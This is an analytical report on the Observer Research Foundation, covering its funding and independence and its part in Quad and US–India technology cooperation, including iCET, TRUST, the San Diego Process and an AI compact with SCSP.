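# The Observer Research Foundation on the Quad and US–India critical technology partnerships

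## What the Observer Research Foundation is and how it works on technology policy

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) is a think tank in New Delhi that works on India's economy, foreign policy and security. Part of its work is on how India should cooperate with friendly governments on artificial intelligence, semiconductors and similar technologies. Its researchers write about these partnerships, and it helps run meetings where officials from the countries involved talk with companies and outside experts. The main partnerships are the Quad, the US–India agreements that began with iCET in 2022 and continued as TRUST, the US-led supply-chain coalition Pax Silica, the EU–India Trade and Technology Council, and India's cooperation with Japan.

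A few terms recur in this report. The Quad is an informal partnership of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. It has no treaty or permanent secretariat, so its work depends on what the four governments agree at each meeting. "Critical and emerging technologies" is the governments' term for technologies they consider important to security and economic strength, such as AI, chips, quantum computing and telecoms. Export controls are rules that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain technologies abroad. Strategic autonomy is India's policy of working with several powers without entering a binding alliance with any of them, so it can belong to the Quad and still buy Russian weapons.

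India wants foreign technology partners because it has the engineers and the market but lacks much of the hardware. It imports its most advanced chips and the machines needed to make them, and it relies on China for many electronic components. Its partners want supply chains that depend less on China, access to Indian engineers and customers, and closer ties with a large Asian state that shares their worry about Chinese power. These aims overlap but are not the same. Japan and Australia get American technology as treaty allies, and India hopes for similar access without a treaty alliance.

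### Origins, leadership and the technology centre

Eurasia Review's profile *Observer Research Foundation* describes ORF as a private, non-profit body set up on 5 September 1990 to influence public policy. India began its economic reforms about a year later, in 1991. According to *The Beginning*, ORF's account of its own history, the founders saw a need for an independent forum as India opened to the world economy, and their first project brought economists and policymakers together to present an agenda for reform. Foreign policy became more prominent later, as ORF moved from domestic questions to partnerships abroad.

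ORF's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) lists Sunjoy Joshi as chairman and Samir Saran as president. Joshi spent over 25 years in the Indian Administrative Service, the country's senior civil service, and handled oil and gas exploration at the petroleum ministry before retiring early in 2009. Saran is the more visible of the two on technology. He founded CyFy, ORF's annual conference on cybersecurity and internet governance, and curates the Raisina Dialogue, ORF's largest public event. He also sits on the board of ORF America and is president of ORF Middle East, which opened in Dubai in 2024.

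The Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology, directed by Sameer Patil, produces most of the foundation's work relevant to this report. Its stated purpose is to advance an Indian perspective on the politics of technology, and it presents India as a bridge between rich and developing countries. Its publications in the year to March 2024 included a study of China's technology exports to the Indo-Pacific and *Fixing Cyber Vulnerabilities*, an agenda for the Quad. Among other units, the Centre for New Economic Diplomacy published a paper on AI governance in India in December 2023, and the Strategic Studies Programme covers US–China rivalry and defence.

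In its annual report, ORF credits its technology centre with a "critical role in shaping Quad's technology cooperation", citing the centre's participation in the Quad Tech Network and the Quad Critical and Emerging Technology Forum, a yearly meeting also known as the San Diego Process. This is ORF's assessment of its own work. Participation is good evidence of access, but showing influence would require comparing what the participants proposed with what the four governments then did.

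ORF America is a separate organisation that outsiders often confuse with its parent, ORF. It describes itself as an independent, non-partisan nonprofit in Washington, established in 2020, and as an overseas affiliate of ORF. Dhruva Jaishankar is its executive director. It raises its own money, including general operating support from the Hewlett Foundation, a large American philanthropy. Hewlett's *Observer Research Foundation America* grant page mentions work on technology alliances in 5G and semiconductors, and a regular dialogue among Europeans, Indians and Americans.

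ORF America also publishes under its own name. Its *Comments (2025)* includes an attack by Marta Bengoa on the Trump administration's car tariffs. The two organizations run some programs together, such as ORF's US–India AI Fellowship, but ORF America's papers should not count as ORF's. Saran's seat on ORF America's board links the two but doesn't prove that they share a position.

### Who pays

ORF publishes its donations by quarter, in one list for domestic contributions and another for foreign ones. *Domestic contributions received* runs to March 2025 and *Foreign contributions received* to March 2026, so the latest Indian financial year that both cover is April 2024 to March 2025. The donations listed for that year total about 554 million rupees, or roughly $6.5 million.

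| Donor, April 2024 to March 2025 | Million rupees | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliance Industries | 225 | 41% |
| Aramco Asia India | 85 | 15% |
| Government ministries and departments | 59 | 11% |
| Gates Foundation | 42 | 8% |
| Facebook, Google and Microsoft | 17 | 3% |
| All others | 127 | 23% |

(Shares do not add to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

Reliance Industries is an Indian conglomerate with businesses ranging from oil refining to Jio, the country's largest mobile operator. It gave about 213 million rupees in 2016–17, and its contribution has barely grown in the eight years since, before adjusting for inflation. It fell to around 100 million in the pandemic year of 2020–21. Counting Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, as a government donor would raise the government share from 11% to about 26%.

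The row for ministries shows that all four Quad governments, whose technology partnerships ORF writes about, paid ORF in that year. American departments gave about 25.6 million rupees, India's Ministry of External Affairs 15.5 million, Australia's foreign ministry 4.9 million and Japan's finance ministry 2.9 million. Together these payments made up less than a tenth of the total but more than four-fifths of what ministries gave. Britain gave nearly all the rest of the ministry funding.

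Companies with a stake in these partnerships have donated to the foundation. Lockheed Martin, the American arms maker, is a regular donor. Apple gave 7.6 million rupees in late 2023, and the chip designer Qualcomm gave 4.9 million in March 2024. The Chinese telecoms firm Huawei is listed once, for 1 million rupees at the end of 2016.

ORF received about 295 million rupees in foreign donations from April 2025 to March 2026, up from 185 million the year before. The Gates Foundation gave 191 million of this, and Google was the only large technology company on the foreign list. The US State Department's payments fell from 22 million rupees to under 6 million, possibly because Washington cut foreign grants in 2025, though ORF gives no reasons. Money specifically for AI is hard to find in either list, but the MacArthur Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* page records $50,000 in 2026 for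 a policy brief on AI for inclusion and related activities.

### How independent is it?

Reliance's funding and board ties give sceptics good reason to question ORF's independence. In 2024–25 Reliance was the only domestic donor whose money ORF labelled as core funding and general grant. The rest of the domestic money was for projects. Core funding pays for the institution itself, so it is harder to replace than the fee for a single study. Two of the eight trustees ORF now lists also hold Reliance posts. Jagannatha Kumar, the treasurer, is chief executive of Reliance Foundation, and B. Srinivasan is a group president at Reliance Industries and heads its corporate communications. In the 2024 annual report, Kumar was the only trustee with a Reliance title. Reliance runs a national mobile network, so it has a direct interest in rules on telecoms, data and AI.

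ORF's closeness to the government raises a different doubt, because it has reason to be careful about criticising the officials who give it access. The Ministry of External Affairs funds ORF, partners with it on the Raisina Dialogue and sends ministers to its events. In 2024 Saran and India's foreign minister co-edited a book about the conference.

ORF defends its independence in three ways. It says in its statement of purpose that it provides non-partisan, independent analysis and wants to hear voices that "question dominant narratives" as well as those that accept them. It prints disclaimers that attribute opinions to authors. It also publishes its donor lists, without which outsiders could not check its independence. Some funders repeat the claim. The MacArthur Foundation calls ORF independent and non-partisan, but in wording so close to ORF's own that it adds little.

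The disclosure is useful but limited. ORF's foreign list gives a date, donor and amount, but no purpose. Its domestic list gives a purpose, but only as one of two broad labels. A reader can therefore see that a chip company paid, but not what for. These records don't show that any donor changed a text. If the money has an effect, it is more likely to be on the choice of subjects and invitees, because that choice is made before any author starts writing and no disclaimer covers it.

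Some ORF publications also have a donor as a partner. In the 2024 report, Joshi named two volumes as the year's most important. ORF produced one with Reliance Foundation and the other, *The India Opportunity*, on electronics supply chains, with the consultancy PwC. PwC gave ORF 2.5 million rupees in the first quarter of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Such volumes are best read as joint products of an institute and an interested party, though they can still be good work.

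### From signed articles to public conferences

Most of what ORF publishes is short. Joshi put the output at more than 2,000 short articles in a year, or five or six a day. Each commentary is written by one or two named people, usually ORF staff, and represents only their views. With so many articles, ORF authors will sometimes disagree with each other, so "ORF argues" is nearly always the wrong way to report a commentary.

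Longer work appears as issue briefs, occasional papers, special reports and edited volumes. Chakrabarty and Paul, introducing a selection of the best, counted nearly 200 briefs and occasional papers in 2025. These publications also name their authors. ORF's *Recent Updates*, for example, credits a March 2024 survey of India–US defence cooperation to Manoj Joshi. The Tribune's *ORF releases Global Quarterly* (2026) reported that ORF added a quarterly in February 2026, with technology as one of its six subjects.

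Patil edits an annual volume on Indian national security with Atul Kumar of the Strategic Studies Programme, and it includes assessments of AI, quantum computing and space. They state in a disclaimer that the volume's views are "solely those of the authors" and do not represent ORF or its officials. They add that ORF hopes the volume will stimulate debate about the strategies India's policymakers need. So ORF chooses the volume's subject and editors, but the authors are responsible for its conclusions.

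ORF also takes part in closed roundtables, to which it or a partner invites a limited group, typically officials, researchers and people from business. The public learns the topic and may get a paragraph about the discussion. In December 2023, for instance, ORF and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute held a roundtable on protecting intellectual property from state-backed cyber-espionage. In February 2024, ORF held one on online disinformation, the fourth in a series with an EU-funded security project. If the organisers publish a summary, it is their own account, which participants have not signed, and a recommendation in it may have come from a single speaker.

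Roundtables can also bring a paper directly to the officials it is meant for. In March 2024 the Economic Advisory Council to India's prime minister hosted a closed session on a carbon-pricing report by ORF and the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. The finance ministry's secretary for economic affairs spoke. Few routes from a think tank to government are more direct, though a hearing doesn't mean the government will act on the report. Sessions described as closed may not be fully private. ORF called a November 2023 exchange with the US ambassador closed-door but linked to a video in its annual report.

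Diplomats call official negotiations Track 1 and talks among private experts Track 2. A Track 1.5 dialogue brings the two groups together, usually in private, so that officials can try out ideas without committing their governments. ORF and a Paris think tank, the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique, held the first India–France Track 1.5 dialogue in December 2023. Diplomats, academics and military personnel, including both countries' ambassadors, discussed how to carry out a roadmap that the two governments had already agreed. Saran has also co-convened an India–US Track 1.5 dialogue on cyber issues, according to the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Samir Saran* profile. Any report from such a meeting belongs to its hosts and has no more legal force than an ordinary think-tank paper, though the presence of officials makes it better informed.

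ORF's public work includes the Raisina Dialogue, which it hosts each year in New Delhi with the foreign ministry. The 2024 edition had 118 sessions and 293 speakers. Narendra Modi and the Greek prime minister opened it, and 20 foreign ministers attended. The annual report lists total attendance as 3,300 in one place and over 3,600 in another, so these figures are best treated as approximate. ORF has since held Raisina events abroad, including a roundtable on the Quad in Tokyo in March 2024.

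Speeches at Raisina are public, and ORF publishes essays alongside them. Researchers who speak there give their own views, unlike ministers, who represent their governments. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Dhruva Jaishankar, the director of ORF America, told the 2026 conference that global conflicts call for "unexpected arrangements" and "carve outs" to balance strategic competition with economic stability. This was his own opinion, not the position of ORF or the Indian government.

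The conference's funding is harder to trace. Saran founded and heads a separate entity, RPIF, which administers the Raisina Dialogue and its associated events. The foreign ministry's largest quarterly payment to ORF, about 21 million rupees, came in the quarter of the 2024 conference, and ORF labels it only as project funding. Over the following financial year, the ministry's payments dropped to less than a third of their previous level. The drop may only reflect the end of India's G20 presidency, for which ORF had run the think-tank track in 2023. But ORF's lists would not show any payments the ministry makes directly to RPIF.

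## The Quad: meetings, recommendations and government action

Technology was a late addition to the Quad's agenda. The four countries first worked together on relief after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, and their officials met informally in 2007. The group dissolved in 2008, when Australia withdrew for fear of antagonising China, and officials revived it in 2017. *Two Decades of the Quad*, a 2024 history by the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) and the East-West Center, dates the technology agenda to March 2021, when the leaders held their first summit, by video, and set up a Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group. By September, ORF researchers were publishing advice on what the working group should do.

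### The arguments of ORF's authors

In *The Rise and Rise of the ‘Quad’*, Pant and Mattoo (2021) collected short essays by ORF researchers ahead of the leaders' first in-person meeting. In their introduction, they argued that military cooperation would not be enough to win over Southeast Asia, where trade matters a great deal, and that without a joint economic strategy the Quad risked "standing on only one leg". They also pointed to a dispute within the group over data localisation, rules that require companies to keep data within a country's borders.

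Companies were already thinking about moving production out of China, which gave India a chance to attract them. In the chapter on supply chains, Akshay Mathur doubted that India could do so without its partners' money, and most Quad initiatives had no funding. Moving production is also expensive, because rival firms often depend on the same suppliers. Mathur cited a McKinsey study of the American computer maker Dell and its Chinese rival Lenovo, which had 4,000 to 5,000 suppliers in their first two tiers and shared about 2,000 of them. He called on the Quad to give Western companies a reason to move factories to India rather than bring them home, and to invest in Indian rare earths. India is estimated to have the world's fifth-largest deposits but accounts for only 2% of production.

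Trisha Ray's chapter covered technology. By 2020 all four governments had moved to keep Chinese vendors out of their 5G networks, Australia first and India last, with an informal ban. Ray saw real agreement here, but noted that the governments still had to say what a "trusted" vendor was, beyond not being Chinese. She also doubted how far India could go. Australia, Britain and the United States had just announced AUKUS, their security pact, and Ray took it as a reminder of "the invisible fence around the US and its treaty partners". India's own 5G standard, 5Gi, could isolate its market from others. Her point about trust still applied in November 2026, when the Quad leaders promised "trusted" AI for the region and again did not define the word.

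Ray also described the Quad Tech Network, a Track 2 initiative in which ORF takes part. Australia's foreign ministry supports the network, which promotes research and public discussion on technology in the Indo-Pacific.

Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, a former director of ORF's technology centre, was more approving in *The Growing Tech Focus of the Quad* (2022), a commentary that ORF republished from the magazine The Diplomat. She argued that the Quad needed to write rules for new technologies because of growing competition with China, citing technology theft and dependence on Chinese suppliers. Most of the piece lists what the Quad's leaders had promised since March 2021, including contact groups on AI standards and a project to map semiconductor supply chains. Her most original point concerns outer space, where India had traditionally sought legally binding treaties alongside mostly non-aligned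 countries. She read India's willingness to discuss looser norms with the Quad as a possible sign of worry about security in orbit. She did not ask whether the promises were funded, which had been Mathur's main complaint.

In their joint 2024 history, ORF and the East-West Center, which the US Congress founded in 1960, concluded that the Quad's greatest asset was cooperation on non-defence matters such as health, climate and technology. They reasoned that rigid blocs were giving way to flexible groupings, and that these matters had arguably become as important to security as military ones.

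A table in that volume, based on data from Georgetown University, shows that AI investment within the Quad flowed mostly between the United States and each of the other three members. Between 2010 and 2021, investors in Quad countries put about $47 billion into AI companies in other Quad countries. The United States was the source or destination of more than 99% of that money. Australia, India and Japan invested only about $330 million in one another's AI companies.

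ORF also gives the Quad a public forum at the Raisina Dialogue, where the four countries' naval chiefs have appeared on panels together. This was useful because, as of 2024, their defence ministers had never held a stand-alone Quad meeting.

According to *Five Takeaways from the Quad Joint Statement*, published by ORF's Washington affiliate, ORF America, after the foreign ministers' meeting in May 2026, the war in Iran and the resulting energy crisis had turned the group's attention to economic security, especially energy and critical minerals. That would bring the Quad closer to what Mathur had asked for in 2021.

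### How the San Diego Process works

ORF's most regular contact with Quad officials on technology comes through the San Diego Process, a yearly Track 1.5 forum. The Near East South Asia (NESA) Center, a US Defense Department institution, publishes summaries of the meetings. Its *Quad Critical & Emerging Technology Forum* (2023) records that 31 people from government, industry, laboratories and universities met in San Diego in August 2023. The six sponsors were ORF, the NESA Center, the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, the Pacific Forum, the University of Tokyo and the Australian National University.

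The forum has three strands: cooperation within the Quad, technology for the wider Indo-Pacific, and domain awareness, which means knowing what is happening at sea, in the air and online. It opens with panels for everyone, and participants then split into a breakout group for each strand. The 2023 agenda had each group meet three times. The group on cooperation within the Quad had to rank technologies in its first session, work out financing, regulation, patents and timetables for the top priorities in its second, and write recommendations in its third. A notetaker compiled the results and an elected speaker presented them to the full meeting. The group ranked rare earths first, semiconductors second, AI third, quantum computing sixth and cybersecurity last of eight.

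The second meeting, at the University of Tokyo in August 2024, had 46 participants, including venture capitalists and lawyers. The organisers consulted the Quad Investors Network, a body launched in 2023 to steer private money from the four countries into strategic technologies. The third meeting, in June 2025, had 73 participants. The NESA Center's *2025 San Diego Process* (2025) lists the Investors Network as a full partner, along with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and a second Indian think tank, the Council for Strategic and Defense Research. The partners planned to hold the 2026 meeting in Australia and were aiming for late June.

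### The Tokyo meeting of 2024

According to the NESA Center's *2nd San Diego Process* (2024), delegates in Tokyo thought the Quad's technology agenda lacked focus. Its long list of technologies strained the four bureaucracies and gave companies little idea of what the governments wanted from them. Delegates asked for a few priorities and for precise problems that private firms could try to solve. They also made 22 recommendations, ranging from a Quad logo to new rules for outer space.

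They were also disappointed in the Investors Network. In San Diego a year earlier, participants had wondered whether it would be a breakthrough or "another half-baked concept that goes nowhere". Delegates in Tokyo complained that the network was loosely organised and had no seed money, so it could not draw in larger private investments. They thought the governments should obviously fund it. ORF and the East-West Center were more positive that year, reporting that the network was helping an Indian company, Epsilon Advanced Materials, to build a $650 million battery materials plant in North Carolina. One successful deal is compatible with the delegates' complaint, and the delegates had less reason to flatter the network than the source of that report, which was the network's own announcement.

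Two of the recommendations were about governing AI. One was that the Quad should decide on its approach to AI regulation and announce it. This was a modest request, since delegates did not mind whether the four countries followed the European Union's risk categories, wrote their own or left the matter to each country, as long as they announced their choice.

The other was a "trusted user" status for AI, modelled on how the financial sector classifies risk. Banks check some customers more closely than others, and an AI scheme might similarly give users with a good record easier access to powerful systems. Delegates hoped it would set common rules for security and ethics without interfering with national policies. The published version does not address the hard questions of who would grant the status and what it would allow.

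None of these proposals can be credited to ORF, because the whole workshop ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The summary attributes the recommendations only to "the delegates" and does not indicate that they all agreed. One proposal was that the Quad promote digital public infrastructure, such as shared identity and payment systems, on India's model, partly because India would lead the work. It may have come from an ORF researcher, an Indian official or a Japanese investor.

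### What the governments did

The foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 26 May 2026 and listed their joint projects in the Australian Foreign Minister's *Factsheet* (2026). The most advanced was in Palau, a Pacific island state, where the Quad is supporting an open radio access network (Open RAN). This is a mobile network with standard connections between its parts, so an operator can buy them from different suppliers. Suppliers were chosen in February 2026, nearly three years after the leaders announced the project. The ministers also planned joint work on 6G standards and a workshop on digital identity, and they reported more than $6 million in awards for six research projects on AI and farming.

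The ministers met again in Manila in July, where they focused on Southeast Asia, and in Atlanta on 31 October. Jha (2026) reported in *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans (Ld)* that in Atlanta they outlined more than $85 million to widen access to trusted AI across the Indo-Pacific, and that the United States committed $10 million to minerals recycling in India and Southeast Asia. The ministers also endorsed Pax Silica and announced a new effort to find chokepoints in the supply of advanced chips and AI hardware before a disruption happens, according to the Japanese news report *日米豪印外相、アトランタで今年3回目の会合 AI支援に8500万ドル超の意向* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

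The Quad leaders met in Manila on 17 November and affirmed a "Super Intelligence Accelerator" to coordinate and fund the AI work, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (2026). A note at the end of the release explains that "Super Intelligence" refers to artificial intelligence in Australia, India and Japan, so the name does not imply machines that surpass humans.

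The table compares five ideas from Tokyo with these announcements. "Absent" means the idea appears in neither the May factsheet nor the Manila release. It doesn't rule out action in late 2024 or 2025.

| Idea from Tokyo, 2024 | Government announcements, 2026 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declare a Quad position on AI regulation | None | Absent |
| Create "trusted user" status for AI | Support for access to "trusted" AI, but no classification of users | Absent |
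| Give the Investors Network seed money | Nothing on the network; a new Business Leaders' Forum | Absent |
| Define which parts of the technology supply chain need strengthening | A search for chokepoints in chips and AI hardware | Partly adopted |
| Speak more openly about the Quad's role in regional security | Joint maritime surveillance, a patrol aircraft exercise and counterterrorism work | Adopted |

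The governments did worst on AI policy. They were willing to pay for access to AI but said nothing about common rules for it. The four governments needed a footnote to agree on what to call the technology, so they are probably some way from agreeing on how to regulate it. The Business Leaders' Forum may produce deals, but it is another meeting and does not provide the money that the Investors Network lacked.

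A match between a recommendation and later government action is weak evidence of influence, as the supply-chain case shows. Quad leaders launched a project to map semiconductor supply chains and find their weak points in September 2021, almost two years before the first San Diego meeting. ORF and the East-West Center described the mapping as done by 2024. The 2026 effort adds AI hardware and aims to act before a disruption, but the governments clearly didn't need the forum to suggest the idea.

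Critical minerals are a similar case. Mathur recommended Quad investment in them in 2021, the San Diego group ranked rare earths first in 2023, and the ministers announced a minerals framework in May 2026. The earlier recommendations may have influenced the framework, but the ministers' concern about arbitrary export restrictions could also explain it on its own. Officials also attend the think tank meetings, and some may bring plans that their governments already have.

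On security, the governments moved only part of the way towards what delegates wanted. Delegates had said that avoiding the subject of China was counterproductive. In Atlanta the ministers condemned "economic coercion" but did not name China (Shalal, 2026, *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions*), and the leaders did not name it in Manila either. Climate, which delegates had wanted included in the Quad's security role, does not appear in the May factsheet or the Manila release.

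### Is the Quad losing importance?

The Manila summit was the first in more than two years and the first that Donald Trump attended. Leaders can overrule reluctant ministries, so the long gap suggests that they had higher priorities. It coincided with trade tensions between the United States and India. Dasgupta (2026) reported in *‘The Quad isn’t out of the woods’* that, after the summit, experts still worried about Trump's transactional style, vague plans on AI and minerals, and each member's trade with China.

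In February 2026 the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, hosted a dialogue that also raised doubts about an older agreement, a 2023 memorandum on semiconductors. Dhruva Jaishankar of ORF America spoke at the public panel afterwards, but his taking part doesn't show that he or ORF shares those doubts.

Defenders of the Quad reply that its work never depended on summits. India's foreign minister recalled in *EAM’s statement to the Press* (Embassy of India in Kathmandu, 2026) that the foreign ministers had met twice in 2025. They met three more times before the leaders gathered in Manila. Lower-level work continued too. In the autumn of 2026, officials held a first forum on fuel security and a meeting on cybersecurity, and observers from the other three countries sailed with the Indian coast guard from Chennai to Perth. Even the $85 million for AI came from the ministers,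 17 days before the summit, and the leaders only affirmed the programme.

This reply is convincing that the Quad is active, but less convincing about the scale of its work. The sums the governments named in 2026 for AI access, farm research and minerals recycling come to about $100 million, less than a sixth of the cost of Epsilon's plant in North Carolina, and the governments have so far only said they intend to provide some of it. Mathur objected in 2021 that most Quad initiatives had no funding. They now have some, but not enough to move an electronics industry.

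## The United States and India: from iCET to TRUST and Pax Silica

India and the United States have arranged their largest joint technology projects bilaterally, outside the Quad. In May 2022, on the sidelines of a Quad summit in Tokyo, Joe Biden and Narendra Modi announced the US–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET). Their national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, launched it in January 2023.

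iCET was a framework and not a treaty, so it bound neither government. The two national security councils ran it. They agreed on subjects, and ministries, science agencies and companies then worked out projects. An ORF commentary on the launch named the US National Science Foundation and India's Department of Science and Technology as the leaders, but this seems to describe only the research side, where the agencies planned at least 25 joint projects.

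Trisha Ray set out iCET's six strands in a chapter of *Aligned but Autonomous*, a volume of essays that Pant and Lall (2024) edited for ORF. In another chapter, Sameer Patil and Vivek Mishra listed some early results.

| Strand | Planned work | Examples by early 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, quantum and high-performance computing | Joint research and standards | $2 million grant programme for AI and quantum technology |
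| Defence | Joint production and research | INDUS-X, a network of start-ups, universities and investors |
| Semiconductors | Chip plants in India, training | Micron plant, up to $825 million; Applied Materials investment, $400 million |
| Space | Commercial work, ties between space agencies | Plans for NASA to train Indian astronauts |
| Talent | University partnerships | None listed |
| Telecoms | 5G, 6G and Open RAN | None listed |

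Companies promised far more money than the governments put into joint research, although India also subsidised Micron's plant. The plant will assemble and test chips. This is a useful start for an industry, but India will still depend on factories abroad to make the chips.

In February 2025 Donald Trump and Modi replaced iCET with TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology). Their joint statement kept AI, chips, quantum computing, defence and space, and gave new prominence to biotechnology, energy, critical minerals and medicines. Its main addition was a promised roadmap for building large American AI data centres in India, covering obstacles to financing, powering and connecting them. The leaders also extended the INDUS-X model from defence to other industries. TRUST put less emphasis than iCET on joint research and more on selling and installing American equipment.

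### Producer or customer?

Ray called iCET the result of a decade-long effort to present India as "an emerging technology power in its own right". Her evidence is mostly about people and services. Indian software firms won American clients in the late 1990s and listed in New York, and Indian engineers became essential to Silicon Valley. She added that India was getting better at keeping its talent. Her evidence for this was that a fifth of Indian AI researchers stayed to work in India in 2022, which means that about four-fifths did not.

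The ORF commentary *iCET: Promises and challenges*, written soon after the launch, took the opposite view, predicting that India would receive more technology than it contributed, unlike Australia and Britain in AUKUS. India spends about 0.7% of its GDP on research and development, less than Mexico, Brazil or South Africa. Its defence laboratories are poor at developing technologies such as AI, and the government had not given private firms the research money it had promised them.

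The disagreement is partly about what counts as a contribution. India clearly supplies engineers, software and a large market. But the commentary's description fits better for the advanced hardware that iCET was meant to bring, and little in Ray's chapter contradicts it.

Neither text is an official ORF position. Ray had worked at ORF's technology centre but was at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, when the book appeared. Vivek Lall, one of the book's two editors, was a chief executive at General Atomics, an American drone maker with a commercial interest in closer defence ties.

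Ray also warned that India depended on China for semiconductors, "particularly digital integrated circuits (ICs) and memory". She wrote that India imported $5.38 billion worth in 2021, including $4.25 billion from China. That is a share of 79%, but she probably misunderstood what the figures cover. Her source, the Observatory of Economic Complexity (OEC), a trade data site, was counting "semiconductor devices". TrendEconomy's *Annual International Trade Statistics by Country (HS)* shows that the customs heading of that name includes solar cells and panels as well as diodes, transistors and LEDs. Integrated circuits have a separate heading.

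Solar equipment could make up about two-thirds of Ray's total. Mercom India's *Solar Imports in 2021 Up by 641% YoY, Exports Rose 58%* put India's 2021 imports of solar cells and modules at $3.52 billion. China supplied 90% of the panels that India imported from April to December 2021, according to pv magazine India's *India's solar cell imports grow as module capacity expands* (2022). If that share held for the whole year, about $3.2 billion of the $4.25 billion from China was solar equipment. China would then have supplied a little under 60% of the rest of Ray's total.

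This is a rough estimate, since the sources may count differently. The share also varies from year to year. OEC figures for 2022 show $3.1 billion of $4.55 billion, or 68%, coming from China. India relies on Chinese electronics, as Ray said, but her 79% figure is better evidence of dependence on Chinese solar panels than on Chinese chips.

### Is a shared rival enough?

*iCET: Promises and challenges* opens by arguing that iCET "holds promise for one reason", namely China. The United States needs India's scientists and engineers to balance Chinese power, and India needs American technology. This explanation is plausible, but the history the commentary recounts shows that a common rival isn't enough.

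The two countries had tried something similar in 2012 with the Defence Technology and Trade Initiative. American officials offered small Raven drones, which the Indian army rejected, and loading kits for transport aircraft, but they refused to share the jet engine technology that India wanted most. Under iCET, the United States promised only to review an application for jet engines quickly. On this account, the US–India efforts lacked deadlines and trust, whereas AUKUS had set dates for trials and its members already trusted one another after decades of sharing intelligence.

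In *US-India Technology Sharing*, a 2023 essay for ORF and Stanford's Hoover Institution, Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan and Ray pointed out that India and the United States had acted against Chinese technology mostly separately. India banned TikTok and other Chinese apps after soldiers clashed on the border in 2020, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Rajagopalan and Ray wanted the two governments to coordinate such measures, share intelligence on cyberattacks and agree on when to retaliate. They also thought the United States would have to provide the technology if it wanted India to make goods it now buys from China.

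Samir Saran, ORF's president, proposed a more ambitious purpose in *India and the U.S. can together make tech more accessible to all* (2023). He urged Biden and Modi to offer developing countries a joint package of technologies, including mobile networks, with pooled funds for large investments. India would contribute its experience with digital infrastructure and its standing among poorer states, while the United States would provide capital and research. Saran hoped this would counter the influence of "techno-authoritarians" and set democratic standards for new technology.

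The main difficulty with Saran's proposal is price. Rajagopalan and Ray noted that Chinese state support allowed Huawei to sell 5G equipment far more cheaply than its competitors. A government with a small budget may care more about price than about the political system of the supplier's home country. Saran recognised that the package had to be competitive and called for investment, but he didn't say who would cover the difference in cost, which makes his proposal more convincing as a reason for cooperation than as a plan.

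### The dialogue with the Special Competitive Studies Project

Saran wrote that article with Ylli Bajraktari, head of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). The former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded SCSP, an American think tank, to work on technology competition with China. ORF's reprint credits only Saran, but a footnote in SCSP's *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact* (2026) lists both men. In June 2025 they spoke at the launch of a Track 1.5 dialogue between the United States and India that SCSP and ORF America organised.

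The organisers wanted to know which technologies deserved priority, what each government would have to change, and how to encourage companies and laboratories to work together. ORF America's *U.S.-India Technology Cooperation Track 1.5 Dialogue* page describes a group of 20 to 30 people, but ORF America reported over 60 at the launch. Participants discussed AI infrastructure, applications, policy and talent. The organisers also aimed to send ideas to the Quad summit due that autumn, but the leaders did not hold it until November 2026.

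A further round took place in New Delhi, and the two organisations published their *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact* in February 2026, in time for India's AI Impact Summit. The *Compact* mentions more than 120 experts over four days, while SCSP's web page for it gives a figure of more than 150 leaders. In the acknowledgments to ORF America's copy, the organisers say they drew on many of the participants' ideas, "though not all". The 18 recommendations are therefore those of SCSP and ORF America, not of ORF, the participants or either government.

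Most of the recommendations assign tasks to particular agencies. The American and Indian standards bodies would form a council to align their rules for testing AI systems and work towards recognising each other's certificates. Development banks would jointly finance data centres, and one Indian office would handle all the permits for building them. The two militaries would test AI in joint exercises. These recommendations are much more specific than the Quad forum's advice from Tokyo, although the *Compact* gives no costs and few dates.

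The organisers want both governments to run a publicity campaign that presents AI as a help to workers and "actively counters anti-AI narratives". This proposal deserves more scepticism. The campaign would include information on safety practices and retraining, but a campaign designed to improve AI's reputation is a poor way to tell people about its risks, particularly when AI companies helped to shape the recommendations.

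Mathew Oommen, group chief executive of Jio Platforms, spoke at the launch and co-chaired the dialogue with Kenneth Juster, a former US ambassador to India. Jio belongs to Reliance Industries, ORF's largest donor. Reliance is building data centres, so it could gain from the faster permits, public finance and cheaper chips that the *Compact* recommends.

This doesn't prove that Oommen or Reliance shaped the text. ORF America raises its own money, and companies that will build the infrastructure have knowledge that officials need. The listed contributors also include people from AMD, Microsoft Research India and Tata Consultancy Services, as well as the US embassy and India's IT ministry. But a co-chair has more influence over a discussion than an ordinary speaker, and the acknowledgments name his employer but don't mention its parent company's support for ORF. The infrastructure proposals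 are best read as advice that an interested company helped to develop.

### Chips and tariffs

In 2018 the United States gave India an export-control status that eases exports of many sensitive goods, which Ray described as exceptional because only treaty allies had held it before. But a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 left India out of the group of close partners with nearly unrestricted access to advanced AI chips and would have capped its imports of them. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

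SCSP and ORF America proposed a website where companies could find both countries' rules, and told India to improve its own export controls and its treatment of foreign investors. They did not ask for an end to controls. Their most unusual idea was to ship used AI chips to India. American data centres replace their processors after a few years, but chips such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 could still run smaller AI systems affordably for schools or farmers. American owners would earn something from ageing equipment, and India would get computing power sooner. The plan would do less for India's hopes of training leading models, which need large numbers of the newest chips.

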